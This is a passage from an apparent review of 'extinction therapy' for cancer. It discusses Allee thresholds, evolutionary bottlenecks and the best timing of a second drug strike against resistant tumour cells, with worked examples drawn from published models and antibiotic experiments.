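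Much of the other evidence comes from glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. *The role of Allee effect in modelling post resection recurrence of glioblastoma* describes a weak Allee effect in cells seeded at 3 to 100 per square millimetre. According to Johnson and colleagues, a weak effect also described the regrowth of patients' tumours after surgery better than simple logistic growth, which slows only through crowding. *A Multi-Compartment Model of Glioma Response to Fractionated Radiation Therapy* reports that describing glioma growth accurately required an Allee term as well as crowding.

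Gerlee, Altrock and colleagues (2022), in *Autocrine signaling can explain the emergence of Allee effects*, grew cells from three patients' glioblastomas at six starting densities. Two cell lines fitted a weak Allee effect and one fitted a strong effect. The strong result is uncertain because the fitted death rate (1.792) is only slightly higher than the birth rate at very low density (1.787), so a small error in either number could mean the effect is weak. With the fitted values, the threshold would be about 1.3% of the density of a full dish.

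In their model, cells release a growth factor that makes themselves and their neighbours divide faster. A weak effect becomes strong once the death rate passes a critical value, as in the drug example above. Gerlee and colleagues suggest blocking the growth factor or making it break down faster, so that the cells left after surgery or radiotherapy would fall below a threshold. They caution that their data do not prove that the growth factor caused the effect. *Emerging Allee effect in tumor growth* (2014) offers another explanation, in which cells switch between moving and dividing depending on crowding, and this switching can make the population shrink where cells are sparse.

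Thresholds also appear in mice. Gerlee and colleagues cite experiments in which transplanted human cancer cells form a tumour only if there are enough of them. The threshold depends on the type of cancer, the strain of mouse and the injection site. But newly injected cells face difficulties that the survivors of a treated tumour may not, because the survivors are already settled in their surroundings.

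Models disagree about what happens when survivors remain in clumps. In simulations in *Spatial interactions modulate tumor growth and immune infiltration*, some cells had enough close neighbours to keep growing even when the tumour as a whole was below the threshold. Models that assume evenly mixed cells may therefore make extinction look too easy. Gerlee and colleagues found the opposite when daughter cells stayed beside their parents and could not move, because trapped cells had no room to divide. A drug that thins each cluster could have different results from one that destroys most clusters and leaves a few intact.

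Thomas and colleagues, including Gatenby, still describe extinction therapy as pushing a tumour below an Allee threshold. The laboratory evidence more often suggests that small populations grow more slowly, with no threshold below which they shrink. The therapy may not need either effect, since models by Patil and colleagues and by Dabi and colleagues leave out Allee effects, and in them a second strike can still eliminate the tumour.

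### Losing the variants that matter

A bottleneck, or drastic fall in numbers, can remove variants by chance. If every cell is equally likely to die, a variant carried by a fraction *p* of the cells is missing from *n* survivors with probability (1 − p)^n. In the numerical example, one cell in 10,000 initially resisted the second drug. Random killing that left 2,100 cells would eliminate that variant 81% of the time, but a variant carried by one cell in a hundred would almost certainly remain.

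Random killing hardly changes the probability that two cells picked at random differ, which is how biologists often measure diversity. If n cells survive, this probability falls on average by a fraction 1/n, or about 0.05% for 2,100 survivors. Rare variants contribute very little to this measure, but they may determine whether the tumour survives the next drug.

Drugs kill selectively. In the example, the first drug takes less than a week to wipe out the cells that were initially resistant to the second. Meanwhile, the probability that two random cells differ in resistance rises from 0.04% to 34%, because cells resistant to the first drug go from very rare to a majority. By that measure the tumour becomes more diverse, but it also becomes much more vulnerable to the second drug.

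The outcome therefore depends on how many survivors resist the next strike. Patil and colleagues count only cells that can grow under the second drug as potential rescuers. Cells resistant only to the first drug do not count, however numerous, although mutation can make their descendants resistant to both. A small population also produces new mutants slowly. At the mutation rate Patil and colleagues use, 2,100 cells produce about one cell resistant to the second drug every 190 days.

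This advantage depends on the two drugs requiring different kinds of resistance. If one cell at the start had a trait that protected it against both, it would have about 16 descendants by day 7. The bottleneck can also make tolerance of the second drug common by chance, if the few cells that the survivors descend from happened to carry it.

The 2020 simulations cannot test this part of the argument, because no cell in them can resist the second treatment. Variety affects those runs only by helping the tumour adapt to the first drug.

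### The extinction vortex and minimum viable populations

Conservation biologists use the term extinction vortex for a feedback loop in which a population's small size causes further decline. Michael Gilpin and Michael Soulé described such loops in 1986. In one, a small population becomes inbred, inbreeding lowers survival or fertility, and the population shrinks further. William Fagan and Elizabeth Holmes (2006) examined ten wild vertebrate populations that were monitored until they went extinct. Yearly declines became steeper and more erratic as extinction approached. The study did not include small populations that avoided extinction.

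*Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia* uses the term more loosely, to mean a series of outside stresses, such as habitat loss followed by hunting. It also suggests that chance loss of gene variants and Allee effects weaken leukaemia cells as treatment proceeds. In treatment, the doctor has to apply each outside stress, whereas a population in a feedback loop would keep declining after the pressure stopped.

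Much of what makes small animal populations die out does not apply to cancer. Cancer cells reproduce without sex, so they do not need mates and do not suffer from inbreeding in the usual sense. Losing variety harms them only when conditions change. An Allee effect could make a tumour grow more slowly because it is small, but only a strong one would keep it shrinking without treatment.

Gatenby and colleagues argue that a population already in decline tends to stay in decline, so a modest extra push may be enough to eliminate it. But a falling total can be misleading. In the numerical example, the tumour shrinks throughout the first week while the cells resistant to the first drug multiply sixteenfold.

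The second strike is also meant to push the tumour below its minimum viable population, the smallest number that would be likely to survive. Ecologists estimate this number for a particular species, over a chosen period and at a chosen level of risk. No single threshold applies to all populations. The chance that n cells die out is (d/b)^n, where d is the death rate and b is the higher birth rate. If viable means at most a 5% chance of dying out, two cells are enough when the death rate is a fifth of the birth rate. The number rises to 29 when the death rate is 90% of the birth rate, and to 299 when it is 99%. With a limit of 1% instead, the numbers are 3, 44 and 459.

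As long as a drug keeps every cell's death rate above its birth rate, a tumour of any size will eventually die out. If the drug stops too soon, a single surviving cell with the birth and death rates that Patil and colleagues give for resistant cells has an 80% chance of founding a new tumour.

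## When to switch to the second treatment

When Gatenby and his co-authors first proposed extinction therapy, they expected the second strike to work best at the nadir, when the tumour is smallest. In their 2020 simulations, it worked best earlier, while the tumour was still shrinking. In two later models, the best time was at or near the nadir. The disagreement matters because striking too early can fail as badly as striking too late.

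### Three models

In the model by Gatenby and colleagues, each cell has a resistance between 0 and 1. The most sensitive cells divide about once a day and the most resistant about once every five days. Daughter cells inherit their parent's resistance with a small random change. Before treatment, the average resistance is about 0.15, and the first drug cannot harm cells above 0.4.

To study timing, Gatenby and colleagues reduced the second strike to a single 20% cut, half the size of the cut in the runs described earlier. If the cut came after the tumour had begun to shrink but before the nadir, the tumour died out in every run. Near the nadir, the same cut only delayed the relapse, in some cases by several years. Once the tumour was growing again, the cut had almost no effect. All these runs included an Allee effect with a threshold of 15 cells. When the researchers made the Allee effect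 stronger, cuts at the nadir also eliminated the tumour every time, but later cuts still failed.

To study when to switch treatments, Patil and colleagues wrote equations for the average number of each type of cell and separately simulated individual births, deaths and mutations. In both models, a cell is either fully resistant or fully sensitive to each drug. They varied the size of the tumour at the switch and ran 100 simulations for each size.

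Switching close to the nadir was most likely to succeed. The best point could fall slightly before or after it, depending on the tumour, but the difference was usually too small to show up in the simulations. Switching somewhat late generally did less harm than switching somewhat early, mainly because a delay gives the first drug more time to kill cells that resisted the second drug from the start. When Patil and colleagues left those cells out, switching before the nadir worked about as well as switching at the same tumour size after it, and sometimes slightly better.

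Dabi and colleagues simulated a tumour that grows from one cell to about a million before treatment. In each cycle every cell divides, the daughters may mutate, and some of them then die. At the drug strength used in most of the timing runs, the number of sensitive cells falls by 60% per cycle, while resistant cells increase by 60%. Resistance does not slow growth in this model. The best time to switch was seven to nine cycles after treatment began, and only slightly earlier when mutations were more frequent. Frequent mutations made success less likely overall and produced a sharp peak at the best time, whereas several neighbouring switching times did almost equally well when mutations were rare.

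Dabi and colleagues then simulated a trial of 50 patients. Each patient's tumour had a fixed history up to the switch, and they ran the rest of the treatment 100 times for each possible switching time. This let them compare different schedules for the same tumour, which is impossible in real patients. At one of the mutation rates they tested, switching exactly at the nadir came within 3% of the best achievable result in about 70% of patients. In many of the other patients, some cells resistant to the second drug were still alive at the nadir, and switching at that point nearly always failed. Continuing the first drug for one or more extra cycles could remove those cells and greatly improve the odds of success.

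In a separate set of runs covering many mutation rates, the tumour died out 99% of the time if no cell resisted the second drug at the best switching time. If resistant cells were present but made up no more than one in a thousand, it died out in 6% of runs, and above that proportion it never did. The 6% is close to the rate expected from a single resistant cell, because in this model the line descended from one such cell dies out by chance one time in 16.

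In more than 97% of the model runs that ended in relapse, cells resistant to the second drug already existed when the treatment changed. The presence or absence of these cells at the switch predicted the outcome better than tumour size did. Dabi and colleagues caution that a model tumour of a million cells cannot contain extremely rare variants. The exact proportion of resistant cells might matter more in a real tumour than in the model.

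| | Gatenby and colleagues | Patil and colleagues | Dabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells before treatment | About 10,000 | 1 million | About 1 million |
| Second strike | One cut of 20% | Continuous drug | Continuous drug |
| First drug after the switch | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Cells that resist the second strike | None | Possible | Possible |
| Allee effect | Threshold of 15 cells | None | None |
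| Best time to switch | While the tumour is shrinking | Close to the nadir, late rather than early | At the nadir or shortly after |

### Why the 2020 result differs

A single 20% cut is a very weak treatment. In the first section's numerical example, it would delay the resistant cells' regrowth by about 13 hours. According to Patil and colleagues, it works in the 2020 simulations because the first drug has already brought the tumour close to the Allee threshold, where a small extra loss can determine whether it dies out.

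Cutting the population during the decline works better than waiting for the nadir. Removing a fifth of the cells during the decline lowers the rest of the curve by roughly a fifth, including its lowest point, so the tumour spends longer at a very small size. A cut at the nadir lowers the population for less of that time. By then the surviving cells have also become more resistant to the first drug, which still has to do most of the killing. Cutting at the very start is no better, because the remaining cells in a full-sized tumour grow into the freed space.

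Waiting to switch also has no benefit in the 2020 model, because every cell is equally vulnerable to the second strike. In the two later models, some cells resist the second drug, and the first drug has to remove them before the switch. Cells that resist the first drug matter less in these models, since the second drug kills them.

Gatenby and colleagues also differed in treating resistance as a matter of degree, but this is probably not what moved the best time forward. When Dabi and colleagues tried a version in which resistance builds up from many small mutations, they still found an optimal switching time, although success fell off less sharply for earlier or later switches.

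The two answers therefore apply to different treatments. The second strike should come during the decline if it is a brief, weak addition to a drug that has nearly eliminated the tumour, and if the tumour has a strong Allee effect. If a new drug replaces the old one and some cells may resist it, it is better to switch at the nadir or shortly afterwards. Laboratory evidence for a strong Allee effect is limited, so the later models are the safer guide for a complete change of drug.

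### The probability of a cure

Patil and colleagues give an equation for the probability that the tumour dies out if the switch happens at time T:

P(T) = e^(−p × M(T)).

M(T) is the expected number of cells that could rescue the tumour, and *p*, the establishment probability, is the chance that one such cell founds a lasting lineage. The exponential comes from the Poisson distribution, as in the previous section.

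The number of potential rescuers is

M(T) = R₂(T) + ∫(0 to T) [μ₂R₁(t) + μ₁R₂(t)] dt + μ₂ ∫(T to ∞) [S(t) + R₁(t)] dt.

Here *S* is the number of cells sensitive to both drugs, R₁ the number resistant only to the first and R₂ the number resistant only to the second. Cells acquire resistance to the first drug at rate μ₁ and to the second at rate μ₂.

R₂(T) is the number of cells that resist the second drug when treatment with it begins. The first drug kills these cells, so R₂(T) falls as the doctor waits longer to switch.

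The integral from 0 to T counts cells that become resistant to both drugs before the switch. They can arise when a cell resistant to one drug acquires resistance to the other. They are included from the moment they arise because they can grow under either drug. The integral increases as the doctor waits, and does so quickly once cells resistant to the first drug are numerous.

The integral from T onwards counts cells that acquire resistance to the second drug after the switch. Their number depends on how many cells can still mutate and how quickly the second drug kills them. The integral is smallest when the switch comes just after the nadir.

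### A worked example

The default rates and starting numbers are those of the numerical example in the first section. Without crowding, the numbers during the first drug are approximately

S(t) = 1,000,000 e^(−1.1t)

R₁(t) = 102 e^(0.4t)

R₂(t) = 95 e^(−1.6t) + 5 e^(−1.1t).

The formulas now include new mutations, so R₁ starts from an effective 102 cells instead of 100. The approximation is good after the first couple of days. The second part of R₂ represents cells that the shrinking sensitive population keeps producing. A resistant cell has a 0.8 probability of establishing, as in the previous section.

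Suppose the switch happens on day 7. About 450 sensitive cells and 1,670 cells resistant to the first drug remain, while the expected number resistant to the second drug is only 0.0036. Around 0.0100 doubly resistant cells will have arisen by then. Under the second drug, the sensitive cells decline at 1.1 per day and those resistant to the first drug at 1.6. A population that declines at a constant rate has a total future of its current size divided by that rate, measured in cell-days. The expected number of new rescuers after the switch is therefore

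0.0000025 × (450/1.1 + 1,670/1.6) = 0.0036.

The total is 0.0172, and the probability of a cure is e^(−0.8 × 0.0172), or just under 99%. The same calculation for other days gives these results:

| Day of switch | Resistant to the second drug at the switch | Doubly resistant cells arising before the switch | New rescuers arising after the switch | Expected total | Probability of cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
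| 2 | 4.43 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 4.68 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 82% |
| 7 | 0.0036 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | 0.0172 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 97% |
| 15 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 77% |
| 20 | 0 | 1.89 | 0.47 | 2.37 | 15% |

The population is smallest on day 6.8, and the best time to switch is a few hours later. The probability of a cure is at least 80% from just before day 4 until the second half of day 14. The doctor can therefore switch almost three days early or nearly eight days late.

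Early and late switches fail for different reasons. On day 2, four or five cells resistant to the second drug are still alive, and any of them could regrow the tumour. Their number initially falls by nearly 80% a day, so waiting a little longer greatly reduces this risk. After the nadir, the main danger comes from doubly resistant cells, whose expected number rises by only about half each day. Switching late is therefore safer than switching early, but it would not be in a tumour whose resistant cells grew faster than its sensitive cells died.

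The 2% for day 2 also reflects a deliberately pessimistic assumption that the tumour starts with 100 cells resistant to the second drug. At these rates, a million-cell tumour grown from one sensitive cell would contain only about five. Starting with five would raise the probability for day 2 to 52% but would hardly change the later figures. A patient who has already received related drugs might have many more.

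Crowding changes these results only slightly. *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer*, a 2023 preprint of the same study, reports a nadir of about 1,470 cells with crowding and about 2,100 without it. Patil and colleagues still find a highest success probability of about 99% with crowding.

### The limit on tumour size

A gram of tumour may contain up to a billion cells. At that density, the model tumour of a million cells would weigh a milligram, far too small to show on a scan.

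In this equation, the probability of cure falls steeply as tumour size increases. If resistant cells make up the same share of a larger tumour, every part of M grows in proportion to the initial number of cells. A tumour ten times as large then has ten times as many expected rescuers, and its probability of cure is the original probability raised to the tenth power. In the worked example, a switch on day 7 would cure 99% of tumours with a million cells, 87% with 10 million, 25% with 100 million and about one in a million with a billion.

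Patil and colleagues calculate that a switch at the nadir can succeed 95% of the time only if the tumour has no more than about 7 million cells at the start. The simplified calculation above gives about half that limit. They also find that the probability of success never exceeds 40% in tumours of more than 100 million cells, whatever the timing. To reach 95% with one drug, the tumour would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than with two, or about 700 to 7,000 cells.

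This is a serious problem for a therapy meant for metastatic cancer, because a cancer visible on a scan already has billions of cells. Patil and colleagues expect further strikes to extend the method to larger tumours, and Dabi and colleagues also suggest adding more drugs. A second drug multiplies the manageable tumour size by thousands, so a third might plausibly make tumours of billions of cells manageable. But neither group has modelled a third strike, and each new drug would have to kill cells that survived all the others.

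Patil and colleagues also point out that they assumed unusually many resistant cells. With five cells per million resistant to each drug instead of 100, the same equations give a limit of about 29 million cells for 95% success. If mutations were also ten times rarer, making resistant cells ten times rarer at the start, the limit would rise to about 1.6 billion. So the 7 million figure depends heavily on the mutation rate, and it could be far too low for some cancers. It could also be too high, because Patil and colleagues find that much higher mutation rates make a two-strike treatment ineffective.

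Patil and colleagues note that an Allee effect could also help, although its strength varies greatly between cancers. They think a cure may be practically impossible when resistant cells are abundant and grow well. They suggest that patients with such tumours might do better with adaptive therapy, which adjusts treatment to control a tumour rather than eliminate it.

### Finding the nadir

The lowest point of the curve is hard to recognise even in a simulation that records every cell. Growth is slow just after it, and Dabi and colleagues note that a doctor may not be able to identify it until well after it has passed. In a patient, the tumour would probably be invisible at that point.

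In the worked example, a scan would reveal little about when to switch. If it can detect the tumour only above 100,000 cells, a tenth of the starting size, the tumour disappears from view on day 2 and reappears on day 17. Switching as soon as it disappears gives about a 4% chance of cure, because too many cells still resist the second drug (the chance would be 56% if the tumour had started with five such cells instead of 100). Switching halfway between the two dates gives 97%, and waiting until the tumour reappears gives 54%.

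In a tumour ten times larger with the same proportions, waiting for relapse before switching would succeed less than 1% of the time, while switching at the midpoint would still succeed 74% of the time. A doctor can use the midpoint only if they can predict when the relapse would have appeared. But the calculation shows why a clear scan is an unreliable signal to switch immediately, since the scan may clear long before the first drug has removed the cells that matter.

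Doctors can use blood markers to follow a tumour after it has disappeared from scans. Patil and colleagues suggest PSA as a stand-in for tumour size in prostate cancer. Doctors can measure PSA repeatedly, and a slowing decline could mean the nadir is near. However, if hormone therapy makes PSA undetectable before the nadir, the marker shows only that the tumour is small.

One way doctors could use a marker is to switch treatments when it falls to a chosen level, but it may never fall that far. In simulations by Patil and colleagues, when the switching size was set below the nadir, the tumour almost never became that small, so the second treatment rarely began and nearly every tumour survived. A marker rule would therefore need a latest date for switching.

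The alternative is to wait for the marker to start rising. Dabi and colleagues tested such rules in another group of simulated patients, using tumour size instead of a marker. Switching after the tumour had regrown by 10% from its minimum typically gave more than a 90% chance of extinction. Waiting for 150% growth lowered this to around 80% and made results vary more between patients. A short delay is acceptable in this model, but in practice a 10% rise in a blood marker may be hard to tell from normal variation between tests.

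Many cancers have no suitable marker, a problem that *Enabling Evolutionary Therapy in Metastatic Cancer Lacking Serum Biomarkers* (2025) addresses. Ovarian cancer does have one, CA125, and the paper cites the protocol of a randomised trial that adjusts chemotherapy as CA125 changes. That trial tests adaptive therapy, which aims to control the disease, so it does not address when to strike a second time.

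Doctors might also calculate the nadir in advance. Patil and colleagues propose measuring how quickly the tumour shrinks while it is still visible. Genetic sequencing, or experiments on the patient's own cells, could then provide an estimate of how many cells resist the first drug and how fast they grow. In the simplest case, the nadir comes at

t = ln(aS₀/gR₀) / (a + g).

Here *a* is the rate at which sensitive cells decline, *g* is the growth rate of cells resistant to the first drug, and S₀ and R₀ are the starting numbers of sensitive and resistant cells.

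This formula tolerates large errors in R₀, probably the hardest of the four quantities to measure. In the worked example, overestimating the number of resistant cells tenfold would put the predicted nadir around day 5.3, and underestimating it tenfold would put it around day 8.2. Switching on those days would still cure 96% and 98% of the model tumours, respectively. The margin for error would be narrower in a larger tumour, and errors in the rates could also matter.

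Where individual predictions are impractical, Patil and colleagues suggest finding the fixed schedule that works best for a whole group of patients. Simulations by Dabi and colleagues offer some encouragement, because the best switching time hardly changed with the mutation rate, which doctors would struggle to measure. It depended more on the strength of the first drug. The best time was between seven and nine cycles when that drug killed 75% of sensitive cells per cycle, and about ten when it killed 65%. Doctors can at least estimate this rate from how fast the visible tumour shrinks.

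## Choosing the second treatment, and whether to give both at once

A well-timed switch still fails if the cells that survived the first drug can also survive the second. This can happen through cross-resistance, where one trait protects against both drugs, so the two drugs need to be ones that cells resist by different means. The opposite of cross-resistance is collateral sensitivity, where resistance to one drug makes a cell more vulnerable to another.

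### How resistance to one drug affects the next

In the previous section's worked example, about 1,670 cells resisted the first drug on day 7, and switching then cured 99% of tumours. Suppose the trait that protects those cells also blocks part of the second drug's effect. Untreated, the cells grow at 0.4 per day, and the second drug normally adds 2.0 per day to their death rate. If the trait blocks half of that effect, the cells still decline, at 0.6 per day instead of 1.6, and the chance of a cure hardly changes. If it blocks more than 80%, the cells grow despite the drug. At 90%, they grow at 0.2 per day and the second strike fails.

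Complete cross-resistance is dangerous even when it is very rare. If one cell fully resisted both drugs at the start, the chance of a cure would be at most 20%, the chance that its lineage dies out by luck. Changing when to switch drugs would not help, because such a cell multiplies under either drug.

Drugs with different targets can still share a resistance mechanism. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013) note that changes in ABC transporters, the pumps that expel substances from cells, can protect against many unrelated drugs. Extra growth factor can protect cells against several drugs that block different signalling pathways. Bozic and colleagues suggest that paired drugs may need very different chemical structures as well as different mechanisms of action.

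Collateral sensitivity adds little when the second drug is already strong. In the worked example, if resistance to the first drug doubled the second drug's effect, the expected number of rescuing cells on day 7 would fall only from 0.017 to 0.016. Collateral sensitivity matters much more when the second treatment is weak, as many of the proposed ones are. If the second drug added only 0.3 per day to the death rate, the 1,670 resistant cells would keep growing at 0.1 per day, but they would decline at 0.2 per day if their resistance doubled the drug's effect. The doctor would also have to continue the first drug, because cells sensitive to both drugs would grow at 0.6 per day under the weak one alone.

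Cancer researchers call the deliberate use of this effect an evolutionary double bind. *Cancer treatment innovators discover Charles Darwin* cites a clinical trial in which cancer cells that had adapted to a vaccine against the protein p53 became much more responsive to chemotherapy. Dabi and colleagues see a similarity with extinction therapy, but in their model resistance carries no penalty. The survivors are vulnerable to the second drug only because the first drug has removed the cells that could resist the second.

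### Which drug should come first

Gatenby and his co-authors recommend starting with the most effective drug available, and Dabi and colleagues support this with simulations comparing a drug that kills 75% of sensitive cells per cycle with one that kills 65%. At one mutation rate, with the best-timed switch, the tumour died out in about 81% of runs when the stronger drug came first and 61% when the weaker one did. With two drugs that each killed 75%, the tumour also died out in about 81% of runs, so weakening only the second drug made almost no difference.

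The first drug has to remove the cells that resist the second, and in this model it kills them as fast as fully sensitive cells. Either drug reduces them about 600-fold by the best time to switch, which is seven cycles for the stronger drug and eleven for the weaker. But during the weaker drug's four extra cycles, cells that resist it multiply more than sixfold, and some may acquire resistance to the second drug too.

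The second drug in these runs was still fairly powerful. At 65%, it shrinks a sensitive population by 44% per cycle. The result is therefore weak evidence about treatments that can barely shrink a tumour, such as some of those Gatenby and colleagues hope to revive.

Patil and colleagues found a case in which a weaker first drug gives the doctor more leeway over when to switch. They compared drugs that add 2.0 or 1.2 per day to the death rate, with the doctor switching when the tumour shrinks to a chosen size. For switches before the nadir, giving the weaker drug first and the stronger one second succeeded at least 80% of the time over the widest range of switching sizes.

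This happens because a tumour takes longer to shrink to any given size under a weaker drug. In the model, resistance lowers a cell's net growth rate, so cells resistant only to the second drug die off faster than sensitive cells do. Under the strong first drug, the resistant cells decline at a rate of 1.6 per day and the sensitive cells at 1.1. Under the weak one, the rates are 0.8 and 0.3, a much larger relative difference.

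Without crowding, the strong first drug shrinks a tumour of a million cells to 100,000 in about two days, leaving around four cells resistant to the second drug. The weak one takes nearly eight days to reach the same size and leaves an expected 0.7 resistant cells. Switching to a strong second drug at that point would cure about 4% of tumours treated first with the strong drug and 48% of those treated first with the weak one. Crowding, which Patil and colleagues include in their main model, reduces the weak drug's advantage.

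A weaker first drug has no advantage if resistance does not reduce a cell's fitness, as in Dabi and colleagues' model, or if no cells resist the second drug when treatment begins. The advantage also depends on switching when the tumour reaches a chosen size. A doctor who switches on a chosen date should have more room for error with a strong first drug. In Patil and colleagues' model, the highest success rate is 99% with two strong drugs and 94% when the first is weak. The stronger drug should therefore normally come first. A weaker one makes sense mainly when toxicity limits the dose or when the doctor is likely to switch too early. If it is too weak, the tumour never becomes small enough for the second strike to work.

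### The case for giving both drugs at once

The strongest objection to extinction therapy is that it gives cells a chance to become resistant to the two drugs one at a time. A cell that resists only the first drug can multiply while that drug is in use, and one of its descendants may later become resistant to the second. If the doctor gives both drugs from the start, a cell must resist both to keep growing.

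Suppose a fraction p₁ of the cells resists the first drug and a fraction p₂ resists the second, independently of each other. The fraction that resists both is then p₁ × p₂. Bozic and colleagues estimated these fractions using growth and shrinkage rates from 20 melanoma patients treated with the drug vemurafenib. They assumed that 50 different mutations could protect against each drug. On their formula, about 12,700 cells in a tumour of a billion resist any one drug, a fraction of 0.0000127. The expected number resistant to both is

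1,000,000,000 × 0.0000127 × 0.0000127 = 0.16.

Most tumours of this size would therefore contain no cell that resists both drugs. But if even one possible mutation protects against both, the expected number of such cells rises to about 250.

Bozic and colleagues found that giving both drugs at once eliminated 99.9% of such tumours, whereas giving them in sequence eliminated none. However, their sequence starts the second drug only after the tumour has grown back to a billion cells. That is the standard practice extinction therapy is meant to replace. Applying the previous section's equation to their rates gives an estimate for a switch at the nadir, which would come after about ten months:

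| Schedule | Cure if no mutation protects against both drugs | Cure if one mutation protects against both |
|---|---|---|
| Both drugs at once | 99.9% | 26% |
| Switch at relapse | 0% | 0% |
| Switch at the nadir (estimate) | 89% | 23% |

Waiting ten weeks past the nadir would raise the 89% to about 95%, so most of the gap that Bozic and colleagues found comes from waiting for relapse. These estimates are far better than Patil and colleagues' results for a tumour of this size, partly because Bozic and colleagues assume fewer resistant cells. Those cells also die almost as often as they divide, so each has only a 7% chance of founding a lasting line. Combination therapy still does better than switching at the nadir, though only slightly when one mutation fully protects against both drugs.

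Many patients have far more than a billion cancer cells. Bozic and colleagues estimated the number in 22 patients with advanced pancreatic, bowel or skin cancer, and the highest figure was 260 billion. If no single mutation protected against both drugs, combination therapy would have a better than 95% chance of curing each of the eight patients with the fewest cancer cells, and a 28% chance of failing in the patient with the most. If one mutation protected against both, Bozic and colleagues would expect the therapy to cure none of the 22.

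The objection is even stronger against versions of extinction therapy that continue the first drug after adding the second. In the worked example, replacing the first drug with the second on day 2 cures 2% of tumours, while adding the second that day and continuing the first would cure 99.9%. If the patient can tolerate both drugs together, this model gives no reason to delay the second.

In a model by Dabi and colleagues without cross-resistance, two drugs that each killed 45% of sensitive cells per cycle did better together than two that each killed 90% did in sequence, even with the best-timed switch. The combination kills sensitive cells more slowly, since about 30% survive each cycle, compared with 10% under a single strong drug. But it also stops cells that resist only one of the drugs from growing. Untreated cells multiply by 1.6 per cycle. Cells that resist one of the weaker drugs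 are still exposed to the other, so their number changes by a factor of 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88. Under the strong first drug alone, cells that resist it multiply by the full 1.6.

### When partial cross-resistance favours a sequence

Dabi and colleagues then let a tenth of all resistance mutations give partial protection against both drugs. They kept the total dose equal, so each drug killed 40% of sensitive cells per cycle in the combination and 80% in the sequence. When these mutations blocked half of each drug's effect, the best-timed sequence eliminated the tumour in 63% of runs and the combination in 10%. The sequence did better only when the mutations blocked more than 40% of each drug's effect.

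The model's survival formula shows why. Each figure below is the factor by which the number of cells of one type changes in one cycle, so a figure under 1 means that type is declining.

| Type of cell | Both drugs at 40% | First drug alone at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to both | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Resistant to the first drug | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| Resistant to the second drug | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Half-protected against both | 1.02 | 0.96 |

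When both drugs are given together, a cell can keep growing if a single mutation half-protects it against both, but not if it is completely resistant to only one. Half-protected cells therefore become more common throughout the treatment and can rescue the tumour.

Under the first drug alone, the half-protected cells at first make up a growing share of the population, because sensitive cells die much faster. Once most of the sensitive cells have died, cells fully resistant to the first drug take over. The half-protected cells then become a smaller share, and their numbers slowly decline. If the switch to the second drug is well timed, few or none may remain to resist it. Stronger cross-resistance weakens this selection against half-protected cells, and the sequence also fails more often, though less often than the combination.

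The size of the reversal depends heavily on the doses, because half-protected cells are close to breaking even under both schedules. They grow by 2% per cycle under the combination and shrink by 4% under the sequence. If each drug in the combination killed 45% of sensitive cells instead of 40%, the half-protected cells would shrink by about 4% per cycle under the combination too. The result of 63% against 10% therefore applies when doctors have to halve both doses, and if patients could tolerate slightly more, the sequence might lose much of its advantage.

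Toxicity may rule out the combination anyway. Dabi and colleagues assume that patients can tolerate both drugs together and that neither drug weakens the other. Holding the total dose equal only roughly represents a limit on side effects, because drugs that harm the same organ are harder to combine than drugs that harm different ones. Patil and colleagues add that the better schedule depends on how much of a drug's effect remains at a lower dose and on whether the drugs strengthen each other.

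Doctors may be able to give drugs both together and in sequence. Each strike in Dabi and colleagues' model could be a combination of drugs, so a doctor could give as many together as the patient can tolerate and keep others for the switch. When Dabi and colleagues varied the balance within a combination, extinction was most likely if both drugs killed sensitive cells at the same rate, even if resistance to one arose more often.

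### Experiments and trials with antibiotics

*Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance* (Angst, Tepekule and colleagues, 2021) describes a direct test of these schedules in bacteria. A robot maintained cultures of *E. coli* in small wells, each representing a hospital patient. Different groups of wells received streptomycin, nalidixic acid, both together, or the two in alternation, switching every two days. In another group, the robot assigned one of the two drugs to each well at random. It also moved bacteria between wells to imitate infection, and replaced some wells each day to imitate patients leaving and arriving.

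When no resistant bacteria came in from outside, the combination cleared the infections throughout the 40-day experiment. Cycling did better than either drug alone but left more wells infected than the combination did. The combination was also the most effective when incoming bacteria were resistant to one drug. When some were resistant to both, its advantage over cycling disappeared and doubly resistant bacteria became common under every treatment.

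Angst and colleagues also tested whether the combination worked only because it contained more antibiotic. In a shorter experiment, they halved both doses so the total matched the dose of a single drug in the main experiment, and the combination still prevented double resistance. This supports giving both drugs at once even when the total dose is fixed, but they had deliberately chosen two drugs with no known cross-resistance. When they cycled the drugs, they also switched on a fixed schedule, so they did not test a switch timed to the population's low point.

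Other pairs of antibiotics may do less well. In *Compatibility of Evolutionary Responses to Constituent Antibiotics Drive Resistance Evolution*, Jahn, Simon and colleagues (2021) exposed *E. coli* to 22 antibiotics and 33 pairs of them. The pairs significantly limited new resistance overall, but some limited it much more than others.

The benefit is harder to find in patients. Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance*, pooled 29 trials with 5,054 patients. The odds of acquiring resistant bacteria were 1.23 times as high with more antibiotics as with fewer, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.68 to 2.25, so the data are compatible with either benefit or harm. Combinations clearly helped against *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, and appeared to do worse against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Most of the trials were too small to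 detect even a large effect on resistance, and many compared entirely different drugs. The odds that side effects would force a change of treatment were 1.61 times as high with more antibiotics (interval 1.12 to 2.31). The review excluded treatments given in sequence, so it does not compare combinations with switching from one drug to another.

Collateral sensitivity can make a sequence work even with doses too low to eliminate susceptible bacteria. In *Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria*, Molina-Hernández, Cuesta and colleagues (2026) modelled a population of up to about 100 bacteria treated with two alternating drugs. In the model, each drug halves the reproduction of susceptible bacteria. Bacteria resistant to only one drug reproduce normally under that drug, but at only 2.5% of the normal rate under the other.

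Without switching, the bacteria always survived. Very rapid switching also failed, because resistant bacteria had no time to spread before the drug changed. The population was most likely to die out when almost all the bacteria were resistant to only the current drug before the switch. Even a few bacteria of other types made survival much more likely. In one case, adding a single doubly resistant bacterium to a population of 97 reduced the chance of extinction from about 55% to 26%.

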